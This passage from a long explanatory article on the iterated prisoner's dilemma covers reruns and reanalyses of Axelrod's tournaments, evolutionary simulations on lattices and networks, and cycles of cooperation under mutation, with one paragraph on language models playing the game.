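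The most successful greedy entry was Paul Harrington's, which came eighth. It played a variant of tit-for-tat until round 37, then defected. After that, it defected at random and increasingly often unless its partner retaliated immediately.

Axelrod simulated a series of later tournaments to find out whether such success could last. Every program began with an equal share of the population, and the higher-scoring ones then spread. The eleven lowest-ranked programs lost half their numbers within five generations. By generation 50, the bottom third had almost disappeared.

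Harrington's program grew for about 200 generations, but it earned its extra points from weak programs, which were dying out. It scored lower against the remaining nice programs than they scored against each other, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct. Tit-for-tat was the most common program throughout and was still growing faster than any other.

The simulation showed that a program's high rank in a mixed field can depend on opponents that soon disappear. Because no new programs were added, the simulation could not show whether a better-designed exploiter would have invaded the survivors.

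### Rerunning the second tournament

Many of the programs made random choices, so the original result was partly luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, measured how much. The 63 strategies from the second tournament survive in Fortran, but the program that ran them is lost, as is the code for the first tournament. The researchers made the old code run on modern computers and connected it to a modern tournament program, so they did not have to rewrite the strategies from descriptions. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times with Axelrod's five game lengths.

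Tit-for-tat had the highest average, 2.88 points per round, and won 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen of Norway, third in the original tournament, averaged 2.86 and won 31 per cent. Seven other programs won the remaining runs. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner in 1980, but other programs won more than a third of the runs.

Borufsen's program usually plays like tit-for-tat, with extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it checks how often the partner has cooperated. It switches to defection if the partner seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time.

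Forty of the 63 strategies changed rank, most by only one to three places. Tester rose from 46th to 36th, and Danny Champion's strategy fell from second to twelfth. Champion's code had a bug that stopped a counter of the partner's cooperative moves from resetting between games. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug but could not tell whether it had affected the original result.

The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average, and only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues attribute this cooperation to the entrants' knowledge of the first tournament. Many had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate with it, so tit-for-tat faced favourable opponents.

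To see how easily a few more entrants could have changed the result, the researchers took 209 other strategies from a modern library and added them to the original field in every possible combination of one to four.

| Strategies added | Fields | Tit-for-tat comes first | Borufsen's program comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
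| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

No newcomer could win when added alone, and even when four were added, one of them won in fewer than 2 per cent of fields. Tit-for-tat's 63 per cent is a share of repeated runs of one field, whereas the 85 per cent at the top of its column in the table is a share of different fields, each counted once using scores from many repetitions. The difference therefore does not show that an extra entrant raised tit-for-tat's chances.

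Tit-for-tat fell to fourth place when Knight and colleagues added all the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament to Axelrod's field. That tournament featured the zero-determinant strategies that Press and Dyson had discovered, along with a few older ones. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first with 2.834 points per round. Borufsen's program followed with 2.825, then generous tit-for-tat forgiving a third of defections with 2.819, and ordinary tit-for-tat with 2.812, less than 1 per cent behind the winner. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. Cooperation was still at 73 per cent, so forgiving players lost little to greedy ones.

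Mistakes changed the ranking much more. When 1 per cent of moves were mistakes, cooperation in the original field fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The winner cooperated in 61 per cent of its moves and tit-for-tat in 70 per cent. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat had won when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a program would misread its partner's last move, but that success did not carry over to the larger field. The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants of 1980, who had no reason to prepare for mistakes.

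In the largest tournament, the 63 original strategies played against all 209 from the library. Cooperation fell to 63 per cent, and Borufsen's program ranked highest of the originals, at 16th. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above it had been trained by computer. Researchers had started with adjustable programs, such as small neural networks or tables of responses to recent moves, and repeatedly kept the versions that scored best. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker ones.

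*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which introduced the trained strategies, reports a similar tournament with 176 entrants. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions. The trained strategies had been trained for this kind of field, however, so their success shows how much a player can gain from knowing its likely opponents. They might do worse in an unfamiliar population.

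Some of the old programs did better in the large field when moves were sometimes changed by mistake. The best of them came fifth when 1 per cent of moves were mistakes and third when 5 per cent were. Knight and colleagues suggest that the programmers had included safeguards that were of little use among the cooperative programs of 1980.

### How much the other entrants decide

The published scores of the first tournament show how little it would have taken to change the winner. Downing's program came tenth and a program by James Graaskamp ninth. Leaving out either one and recalculating the averages gives a new winner:

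| Programs in the first tournament | Winner | Winner's average | Tit-for-tat's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All fifteen | Tit-for-tat | 504.5 | 504.5 |
| Without Downing | Nydegger | 509.3 | 497.9 |
| Without Graaskamp | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 514.1 | 497.9 |

Rudy Nydegger's program earned only 158 points against Downing's, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's earned 310 against Graaskamp's. Axelrod called Downing's and Graaskamp's programs "kingmakers" because they did poorly themselves but largely determined the ranking of the top programs.

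In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the same scores to test whether tit-for-tat would have won under other rules. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 ways to form the groups, tit-for-tat reached the final most often, in 42 per cent of cases, but won the tournament in only 11 per cent. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won in 30 per cent. The program that had come sixth in the original tournament, which Amnon Rapoport wrote with William Stein, won in 25 per cent. Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat, is a different person.

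The margins in these finals were tiny. In one, Stein and Rapoport's program scored 1,796 points, while tit-for-tat and Nydegger's program scored 1,795 each. Finalists were nearly always nice, so they earned about 600 points from one another and were separated only by their play at the very end. Against tit-for-tat, the two most frequent winners had the same scores as a program that cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice. They would have had no such opportunity in Axelrod's second tournament, because its ending was unknown. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of a known last round than about reciprocity, and nice programs still won 99.7 per cent of the tournaments.

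Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Tit-for-tat came last with none, while a program that had come eleventh on points outscored twelve. This ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking by points, with a correlation of −0.10, and in a 2004 tournament of 223 programs the correlation was −0.45. García and Traulsen call tit-for-tat's success "highly environment dependent", since a tournament that rewarded pairwise victories would have had a very different result.

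Ranking strategies by victories instead of total points changes the game as well as the tournament. If all that matters is finishing ahead of the partner, one player's gain is the other's loss and mutual cooperation is worth nothing. Axelrod notes that always-defect is then the best strategy at any w. His criterion of total points suits players who want the points themselves, such as animals whose points stand for offspring, but not rivals who need to finish ahead.

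Tournament results may also depend on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues suggest a prisoner's dilemma with T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, in which a player who is exploited once loses as many points as 200 rounds of mutual cooperation would earn. They suspect that tit-for-tat would not win with these payoffs, though they did not run the tournament. By Axelrod and Hamilton's formula, tit-for-tat would resist invasion only if games lasted more than 100 rounds on average, compared with three under the standard payoffs.

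Axelrod had tested the second tournament against changes in the field himself. He found that an entrant's scores against five of the programs predicted its overall average almost perfectly, and he treated each of the five as representing a type. He then calculated what the results would have been if each type in turn had been five times as influential. Tit-for-tat won in four of these cases and came second in the fifth, behind a program that had originally come 49th. It also won when he gave more weight to the part of the scores that the five types did not explain. These tests, like the added entrants in the 2025 reproduction, are evidence that tit-for-tat does well in fields made up largely of the 1980 programs, but they don't cover fields as different as the one with 272 strategies.

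Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from the tournaments and his proofs: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The second has held up best for long games with an unknown end. Nice programs, which are never the first to defect, dominated both original tournaments and the two-stage version of the first. The leaders of the 272-strategy tournament also cooperated strongly with each other. Axelrod limited this advice to partners who are likely to meet again and will return cooperation.

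The results also support reciprocity, but not the rule of answering each defection with exactly one defection. Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament, and generous strategies came out slightly ahead in the field with Stewart and Plotkin's entries. Too much forgiveness lowered a program's score when programs like Tester were present. Axelrod acknowledged that the best level of forgiveness depends on the opponents, although he thought that retaliating about once per defection would work well in most settings.

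The other two pieces of advice fit the original field of entrants better than later fields. Knight and colleagues say the winners of the largest tournament follow different principles, which three of these researchers had identified in earlier work. These include being "a little envious", adapting to how cooperative the others are, and being clever where it helps. The complicated programs of 1980 often failed because they misjudged their partners, whereas the trained ones had learned from many games. Being slightly envious helps the trained programs while there are weak strategies to exploit, as it helped Harrington's program for 200 generations.

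### What players know about the end

An online tournament for amateurs showed which strategies did well when players knew which round was the last. Each game lasted exactly 100 rounds, and the payoffs were T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Entrants submitted 21 different strategies, and the organiser added one that played at random. The winner resembled tit-for-tat but always defected in the last two rounds. None of the completely nice strategies reached the top five. Always-defect lost no game but finished among the last because it earned so little in each.

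One elaborate program, which built a statistical model of its partner, scored about 3,200 points and did worse than random play. Like Downing's program, it opened with a defection. After the organiser changed its opening moves to cooperation, it scored more than 7,200.

The organiser then added eleven strategies from a second group of people and simulated a thousand generations of selection. By generation 600 only three strategies remained. Two of them, with 1,624 copies between them, defected in the last two rounds. The third, with 374 copies, defected in the last three. These were the points for a whole game:

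| Points to the player below, against: | Defects in last two rounds | Defects in last three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects in last two rounds | 394 | 390 |
| Defects in last three rounds | 397 | 391 |

Defecting one round earlier earned more against either kind of partner. By generation 1,000, the strategy that defected in the last three rounds had 1,374 copies, and the other two had 625 between them. Yet copies of the winning strategy earned 391 points from each other, 3 fewer than the copies they were replacing had earned among themselves.

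A strategy that defected in the last four rounds would have earned 394 points against the new majority and could have replaced it in turn. The same advantage exists at every earlier round, so selection can move defection earlier step by step, as backward induction predicts, without any player reasoning that way. Here the process stopped at round 98 because nobody had submitted a strategy that started defecting sooner and otherwise played as well. With a steady supply of new strategies, defection would have kept spreading to earlier rounds.

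When the end is uncertain, results depend on how likely each round is to be the last. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, set language models against ten classic strategies in evolutionary tournaments where that chance was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. These chances correspond to w = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and tit-for-tat resists invasion at the first two values but not at the third. The models knew the payoffs and the chance of ending, and gave a reason for every move. They almost always survived the five phases of selection. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models remained cooperative even in hostile populations, with disastrous results. In a separate tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model and still did better than OpenAI's. The written reasons often mentioned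 the chance of ending and the partner's likely strategy, but this reasoning did not always lead to good moves. At a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini defected against a generous tit-for-tat player for a short-term gain, although returning to cooperation would have earned it more points. The differences between companies are tentative, because the researchers ran each condition only once, with 24 players, and used small or early models that newer ones have far surpassed. The classic strategies also did not include always-defect, the greediest opponent.

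## Simulations on lattices and networks

In the computer tournaments, every program played every other. On a lattice or network, players meet only their neighbours. Strategies also spread between neighbours, either by imitation or when a neighbour's offspring replaces a player who dies. Players with the same strategy therefore end up side by side, even if they start out scattered at random. This produces the clusters that reciprocators need to displace defectors. But neighbours also compete for the same places, which can work against reciprocators.

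### One lattice, step by step

Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, used a square grid of 128 by 128 sites whose opposite edges join, so that no player sits at a border. They scattered always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and random players over it in equal numbers, then repeated three steps 500 times:

1. Each player plays a game of 2,000 rounds with each of its eight neighbours.
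2. Each player compares its total score with those of the eight neighbours.
3. Each player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among the nine.

When nobody made mistakes, defectors spread briefly, but within a few dozen repetitions tit-for-tat held most of the grid.

A small patch shows why. Suppose that nine tit-for-tat players form a three-by-three block in a grid of defectors. These are their total scores against eight neighbours, with the standard payoffs:

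| Player | Tit-for-tat neighbours | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat, centre of the block | 8 | 240 | 48 |
| Tit-for-tat, middle of a side | 5 | 177 | 33 |
| Tit-for-tat, corner | 3 | 135 | 23 |
| Defector touching three of the block | 3 | 92 | 28 |
| Defector touching two | 2 | 88 | 24 |
| Defector touching one | 1 | 84 | 20 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 80 | 16 |

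At w = 0.9, a corner player scores 105 points fewer than the centre player because five of its partners are defectors. It still outscores every defector, so all 16 defectors around the block switch to tit-for-tat and the block grows to five by five.

At w = 0.5, the corner players earn less than most of the defectors next to them. They keep their strategy only because they are also next to the centre player, who has the highest score nearby. The block grows to 21 players, even though at this w tit-for-tat cannot spread in any mixed population where players pair at random.

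A lone tit-for-tat player disappears even at w = 0.9, because it scores 72 and the defectors around it score 84 each. Two side by side survive, because they score 93 each and no defector touching them scores more than 88. If 5 per cent of players use tit-for-tat and are placed at random, about a third start next to another tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat can therefore spread from a share that would be too small under random pairing.

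### Tit-for-tat against always-defect on a ring

Copying the best-scoring neighbour favours clusters, because players at a cluster's edge keep their strategy if their best-scoring neighbour is inside it. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, used a rule without this advantage. They placed tit-for-tat and always-defect players at random on a ring of 500 sites, where each played its two neighbours for the standard payoffs. Players with lower totals tended to die sooner, and a copy of a randomly chosen neighbour then filled the empty site.

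Long runs of each strategy soon formed. Always-defect took over when w was below 0.6 and tit-for-tat when w was above it, whatever the starting shares. Once the runs have formed, only the players at a boundary matter, because a player who dies inside a run leaves its place to another of the same kind. Each boundary player has one neighbour of each strategy, so tit-for-tat advances if

R/(1 − w) + S + wP/(1 − w) > T + wP/(1 − w) + P/(1 − w),

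which simplifies to

w > 1 − (R − P)/(T − S) = 0.6.

A population split evenly between the two strategies gives the same comparison under random pairing, so the threshold share x* is also exactly one half at w = 0.6. But on the ring, the boundary moves the same way whether tit-for-tat players are common or rare. By the paper's formula, a single tit-for-tat player at w = 0.9 has about a 19 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, compared with 0.2 per cent for a neutral mutant on a ring of 500.

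The ring also makes it harder for a tit-for-tat population to keep out always-defect players. On the ring, w must be above 0.6, compared with 0.5 under random pairing. Nakamaru and colleagues attributed this to spite, because a player who lowers a neighbour's score hastens that neighbour's death and may then fill the empty place.

At w = 0.7, a tit-for-tat player surrounded by its own kind scores 20 points, and a lone defector scores only 14.7. But the defector's spite lowers its neighbours' scores to 12.3, so they are likely to die first. If a copy of the defector replaces one of them, the two defectors are neighbours and score 10.7 each, less than the tit-for-tat players beside them, so clustering stops the invasion. In a version of the model that ignores clustering, as if everyone changed places after each replacement, tit-for-tat needed a w above 7/9 to keep defectors out.

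The researchers also studied a square lattice with eight neighbours per player. The thresholds for w in the table come from their calculations for just these two strategies:

| Arrangement | Tit-for-tat keeps out rare defectors above | Rare tit-for-tat players displace defectors above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairing | 0.50 | never |
| Ring, two neighbours | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ring, ignoring clustering | 0.78 | never |
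| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Between the two values for the square lattice, the outcome depends on the starting shares. On a 100 by 100 grid at w = 0.6, tit-for-tat won all 50 runs when it began with 70 or 90 per cent of the sites and lost when it began with half or fewer. This dependence should vanish on an infinite lattice, because each strategy would form a large patch somewhere by chance, and the movement of the boundaries would then decide the result.

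### How players are replaced

*Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) compares several replacement rules on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, k. Players play the donation game, with cost c and benefit b, and their scores are assumed to affect reproduction only slightly. Under the birth-death rule, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under the death-birth rule, a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the site in proportion to their fitness.

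The table gives the smallest ratio of benefit to cost that reciprocators need at w = 0.5:

| What reciprocators achieve | Birth-death, k = 3 | Birth-death, k = 10 | Death-birth, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 10 | Random pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They keep out rare defectors | 2.50 | 2.11 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Selection favours a single reciprocator | 3.25 | 3.73 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 4.00 |
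| Selection favours them at every share | 4.00 | 11.00 | 1.86 | 5.29 | never |

Under death-birth replacement, a network makes all of these easier to achieve, especially when each player has few neighbours. The players competing for an empty site are often not neighbours, so a defector gains less by harming a neighbour. Under birth-death replacement, a network helps a single reciprocator spread but also makes it easier for defectors to invade an established population of reciprocators. Comparing scores with one random neighbour gave exactly the same results as birth-death, and imitating neighbours in proportion to their fitness gave results similar to death-birth.

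The difference is greatest in short games. At w = 0.1 and k = 3, a single reciprocator needs a ratio of only 2.67 under death-birth replacement, compared with 21.25 under birth-death and 28 with random pairing. At w = 0.9, the required ratios are 1.12, 1.25 and 1.33, so they are low almost entirely because of repetition.

In a one-round game, reciprocators are just cooperators, and only the network can help them. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* confirms earlier findings that cooperation prevails only if b/c exceeds k under death-birth replacement or k + 2 under imitation, and that defection always prevails under birth-death. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, showed that no starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors changes the result for birth-death.

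Whether structure helps cooperators depends on the step at which scores count, not on whether birth or death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* found that structure can help cooperators in one-round games if scores influence the second step, when the choice is among neighbours. If scores influence only the first step, when the whole population competes, cooperation is never favoured under weak selection. The rule on Nakamaru and colleagues' ring is of this unfavourable kind, because scores determine who dies and chance determines which neighbour takes over. Tit-for-tat's success there therefore depends on retaliation as well as clustering.

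Players with more neighbours may also make more mistakes, because they have more histories to remember. Ohtsuki and Nowak assumed that a tit-for-tat player's mistake rate rises from about 12 per cent with three partners to 25 per cent with ten and 45 per cent with a hundred. Even in endless games under death-birth replacement, selection then favours a single tit-for-tat player only if b/c exceeds 1.29 with three partners, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. Any similar increase in mistakes would also favour having few partners.

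### When few neighbours let newcomers in

Sparse networks can also destabilize populations that are stable under random pairing. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, calculated when residents resist two kinds of newcomer at once under birth-death replacement. Residents had to be fitter than each kind of newcomer, and neither kind could be more likely to take over than by luck alone. The populations ranged from 11 to 200 players, ten of them newcomers.

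One example was a coordination game with three conventions, in which players do best by following the same convention as their partners. Any of the three is stable in a large population that mixes freely. When players had few neighbours, only the convention that gave its users the highest payoff remained stable, because clusters of newcomers could overturn the other two. Having few neighbours also destabilised a convention in which animals fight for what they own and yield what they don't.

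These examples don't include tit-for-tat, but the paper's formulas for two strategies can be applied to it. With the standard payoffs and a large population, they give the following results:

- At w = 0.57, a tit-for-tat population resists replacement by a lone defector's descendants if players have six or more neighbours, but not if they have three to five.
- At w = 0.65, a population of defectors resists replacement by a lone tit-for-tat player's descendants if players have ten or more neighbours, but not if they have three to nine.

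Both populations would resist replacement under random pairing. Under the birth-death rule, having fewer neighbours helps whichever strategy would win under random pairing if both started with equal shares. That strategy is tit-for-tat when w is above 0.6 and always-defect when w is below 0.6. As the number of neighbours falls towards two, both thresholds approach 0.6, the value on the ring. The death-birth rule has no such turning point, and a sparse network helps tit-for-tat in short games too.

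### Space and forgiveness

Under random pairing with the standard payoffs, generous tit-for-tat players can safely forgive at most a third of defections. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players on a lattice can forgive more. He used 121 strategies in infinitely repeated games. Each strategy responded only to the partner's last move, with some chance of a mistake.

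When he paired the strategies at random, defectors spread first, but nearly strict tit-for-tat had eliminated them by generation 250. Strategies that forgave 10, 20 and finally 30 per cent of defections then took over in turn. He next put the same strategies on a 100-by-100 grid where each player copied its best-scoring neighbour. The strategy that forgave 10 per cent usually won there, but this was an artefact of the grid's small size. Under random pairing, the 30 per cent strategy had shrunk to less than a trillionth of its original share before recovering, so it died out on a grid with only 10,000 sites.

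Grim therefore kept reintroducing strategies. When he started with eight strategies and scattered a random replacement over the grid whenever one died out, populations almost always settled on forgiving 40 to 60 per cent of defections. When he instead added a cluster of six players with a random strategy in every generation, populations settled on 50 or 60 per cent.

A lattice can protect players who forgive this much. Suppose that everyone forgives 60 per cent of defections, mistakes are rare enough to ignore, and one player always defects. The defector averages 3.4 points per round from each neighbour, while generous players earn 3 from each other, so defectors would spread under random pairing. On the lattice, the defector earns 27.2 points per round from its eight neighbours, more than the 24 earned by a generous player with no defector nearby, and all eight neighbours copy it.

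The nine defectors now mostly play against one another. The four at the corners score 20, but each touches a generous player who scores 21.4, so they switch back to generosity. The four at the sides do the same in the next generation, leaving one defector, and the cycle starts again. Grim reports a similar pattern: a lone defector's territory grows and shrinks periodically without spreading further.

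Forgiving one-third of defections, the familiar limit, still gave the highest-scoring population on the lattice that no single newcomer could invade, but a block of four players who forgave half of defections could take it over. When Grim tested blocks and crosses of up to 16 players, the highest-scoring strategy that none of them could completely replace forgave two-thirds of defections. He did not prove this limit. More generous populations still seemed to do better when only a quarter or half of the players updated at a time, although the regular patterns of growth broke down.

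Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau simulated players who make mistakes on a lattice, with no forgiving version of tit-for-tat among the strategies. When mistakes were very rare, tit-for-tat eliminated the defectors but then lost most of the lattice to always-cooperate, whose players did not retaliate against one another. When players made mistakes about half the time, defectors won.

The researchers then let players copy a successful neighbour's mistake rate along with its strategy, and sometimes altered the copied rate at random. This is the "mutation" in their title, and it adds no new strategies. In simulations where mistake rates typically began near one in 10,000, tit-for-tat took over the whole grid when at least about 1 per cent of copied rates were altered. Its average mistake rate fell sharply because some changes made players more accurate, and selection spread those players. Cooperation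 broke down when more than about 80 per cent of copied rates were altered, because copying no longer reliably passed on accuracy.

The takeover did not happen when Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau drew each player's partners from the whole grid. They connect their result to cooperation among molecules at the origin of life, but the simulation contains no chemistry. It supports the narrower conclusion that tit-for-tat can overcome its weakness to mistakes if accuracy is inherited and neighbours stay together.

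### Repetition with a little assortment

Most of these models allow only a few strategies, which leaves out many of the neutral mutants that can undermine cooperation. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García and colleagues allowed any strategy that a finite automaton can play. A finite automaton has a finite number of internal states, each with a fixed move, and the partner's moves determine which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and mutation can add any number of further states.

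Without assortment, repetition did not lead to high levels of cooperation. Populations kept moving between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common. Neutral mutants repeatedly made it possible for other strategies to invade. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, more sophisticated strategies have the same problem.

Repetition combined with only a small amount of assortment produced high levels of cooperation, mostly through strategies that responded to the partner's behaviour. The standard payoffs may explain why so little assortment can be enough. If players meet their own kind with probability r and otherwise meet someone at random, then at w = 0.9 rare tit-for-tat players spread among defectors if r is above 1/21, as in Axelrod's clusters.

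The same assortment gives cooperation some extra protection. Always-cooperate players can still drift into a tit-for-tat population, but a rare defector now meets other defectors more often and earns less:

| Assortment (r) | Can rare tit-for-tat players invade defectors? | Share of always-cooperate players that lets defectors into a tit-for-tat population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | 44% |
| 0.05 | Yes | 47% |
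| 0.1 | Yes | 51% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 58% |

A small r therefore makes it much easier to leave defection but only slightly harder to leave cooperation. This can change which state lasts longer, although the cycles continue.

Assortment alone would have to be much stronger. In a one-round game, cooperators can enter a population of defectors only if r is above 1/3, and can keep defectors out only if r is above 1/2. These calculations assume everyone competes with the whole population. If players compete mainly with their neighbours, spite can cancel some or all of the benefit of assortment, as it does for one-round cooperators under birth-death replacement.

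## Simulations with continual mutation: how cooperation collapses and returns

When w is high enough, always-defect players cannot invade a tit-for-tat population until enough always-cooperate players have drifted in. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant drifts into the population until a strategy that could not invade before earns more than the residents. In simulations with a continual supply of mutants, cooperation repeatedly collapses in this way and later returns. Researchers disagree about how much of the time these populations spend cooperating.

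### How far a collapse goes

Suppose that shares t, a and d of a large population play tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect, and that players meet at random. At w = 0.9 their average scores are

tit-for-tat: 30(t + a) + 9d

always-cooperate: 30(t + a)

always-defect: 14t + 50a + 10d.

Rare defectors spread once a exceeds 4/9, or 44 per cent. For other values of w the threshold is 1 − 1/(2w), which approaches one half as games get longer but never exceeds it. Defectors can therefore always spread in a population in which more than half of the players never retaliate.

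Defectors who get in do not always take over, because always-cooperate players earn 9d points less than tit-for-tat players and lose ground to them. The outcome depends on the quantity Z = 17t − a − 1. Under the standard rule for calculating the next generation,

new Z = Z × [30(t + a) + 10d] / (average score).

The multiplier is always positive, so Z never changes sign. Z is −1 when everyone defects, so a population that starts with a positive Z can never reach that state. Tit-for-tat therefore drives the defectors out if 17t is greater than 1 + a, and the defectors take over if 17t is smaller. With no always-cooperate players, the threshold for t is the familiar 1/17. When a few defectors enter a population of cooperators, they take over only if always-cooperate players already make up 8/9 of the population. For other values of w, this share is 2 − 1/w, twice the share at which defectors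 can enter.

| w | Always-cooperate share that lets defectors in | Share at which they take over completely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 99% |

Suppose always-cooperate has drifted up to 70 per cent of the population at w = 0.9 when a few defectors arrive. Under the replicator equation, the defectors rise to about half of the population and then die out, leaving 89 per cent tit-for-tat and 11 per cent always-cooperate. The defectors have removed most of the players they could exploit, and always-cooperate has to start drifting up again.

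Cooperation therefore collapses completely only if defectors arrive late. When mutations are rare, drift usually continues until either tit-for-tat or always-cooperate has replaced the other, and if always-cooperate has won, the next defector meets nobody who retaliates. If mutation keeps supplying defectors, some are likely to arrive while tit-for-tat can still recover. This difference in timing explains much of the disagreement about how often cooperation survives.

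### How reciprocity returns

After a collapse, reciprocators have to start again from a few players. These small groups usually die out, even when selection favours them, so a population can spend a long time defecting before reciprocators spread again.

The first reciprocators to succeed are usually strict. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations of players who respond only to the partner's last move, tit-for-tat displaced the defectors and then gave way to generous players. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat could start this process when the population contained a variety of strategies, but was much less likely to in a uniform one. Grim later found the same succession under random pairing.

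The standard payoffs show why generous players spread after strict ones. In very long games with mistakes in 1 per cent of moves, a player who forgives a third of defections averages 2.92 points against strict tit-for-tat players, who average 2.25 against each other. Against a defector, the generous player averages 0.69 and a strict one 1.02. A generous newcomer therefore earns more than the strict players once defectors make up less than about two-thirds of the population. Without strict players, generous players would need to make up a third of the population to outscore defectors. If strict players are already established, generous players can spread from a much smaller share.

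### Cycles among three strategies

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate in finite populations with mutation. The populations cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. Yet a population could spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though always-defect was the only strategy that scored strictly higher against itself than either alternative scored against it.

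How long a population keeps a strategy depends on how often mutants with other strategies arise and how likely they are to take over. Suppose mutation produces all three strategies equally often. Among 100 defectors, at w = 0.9 and under very weak selection, a tit-for-tat mutant is about 1.2 times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant. An always-cooperate mutant in a tit-for-tat population is neutral, so its chance is slightly lower. Always-defect is stable in an infinite population, but that gives it no advantage over tit-for-tat here, because a tit-for-tat mutant is at least as likely to replace it by luck as an always-cooperate mutant is to replace tit-for-tat.

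Imhof and colleagues also deducted a small amount from tit-for-tat players' payoffs for keeping track of their partners, which the other two strategies don't need to do. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined the effect of this deduction in an infinite population, using the standard payoffs and endless games. If the deduction is 0.1 point per round and d is the defectors' share of the population, tit-for-tat averages 2.9 − 2d and always-cooperate 3 − 3d, so tit-for-tat earns more only while defectors exceed 10 per cent. When defectors are rarer, selection favours always-cooperate, which no longer has to rely on drift to spread. Without mutation, any such deduction eventually leads to universal defection.

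Mutation can prevent this. Toupo and colleagues allowed only one kind of mutation at a time, such as tit-for-tat players turning into always-cooperate players. Each of the six possible one-way mutations among the three strategies produced lasting cycles for suitable costs and mutation rates, always in the same direction. Some combinations of cost and mutation rate led to a steady mixture with substantial cooperation. When tit-for-tat players turned into always-cooperate players, universal defection also remained stable, so the outcome depended on the starting share of each strategy. If both the cost and the mutation rate were high, defectors won from almost every starting mixture.

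These cycles can continue without mutations into tit-for-tat, because a strategy in an infinite population can become extremely rare without dying out. In a finite population, the last tit-for-tat player can disappear, and cooperation then can't return until a new one appears.

Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, studied costs for complicated strategies more generally. Even small costs made always-defect the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the costs were small enough, "almost neutral" mutants could still become common by chance and allow the population to move away from defection.

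### Every equilibrium has an exit

The cycle through always-cooperate is an example of a more general result. García and van Veelen report their proof that, when games are long enough, every equilibrium strategy (one that is a best reply to itself) is open to invasion in two steps. Some neutral mutant can become common and let in a second mutant that the original population would have kept out. Boyd and Lorberbaum had already shown that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable, whereas the later result concerns this sequence of invasions.

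Cooperation can also invade a population of defectors if enough suspicious tit-for-tat players drift in first. In García and van Veelen's example, w = 0.75 and the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. Defectors can then invade a tit-for-tat population only once always-cooperate makes up 56 per cent of it, whereas cooperation can invade a population of defectors once suspicious tit-for-tat players make up 26 per cent.

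How soon a population leaves cooperation or defection depends on both these shares and how readily the necessary mutants arise. García and van Veelen represented strategies as finite automata, and each mutation added or deleted a state, changed the move in one state or redirected one transition. A single mutation can turn tit-for-tat into always-cooperate by changing the move in its defecting state. A one-state defector must gain a second state and a link to it before it can become suspicious tit-for-tat. Leaving cooperation therefore takes fewer mutations, although the mutants must drift to a larger share of the population.

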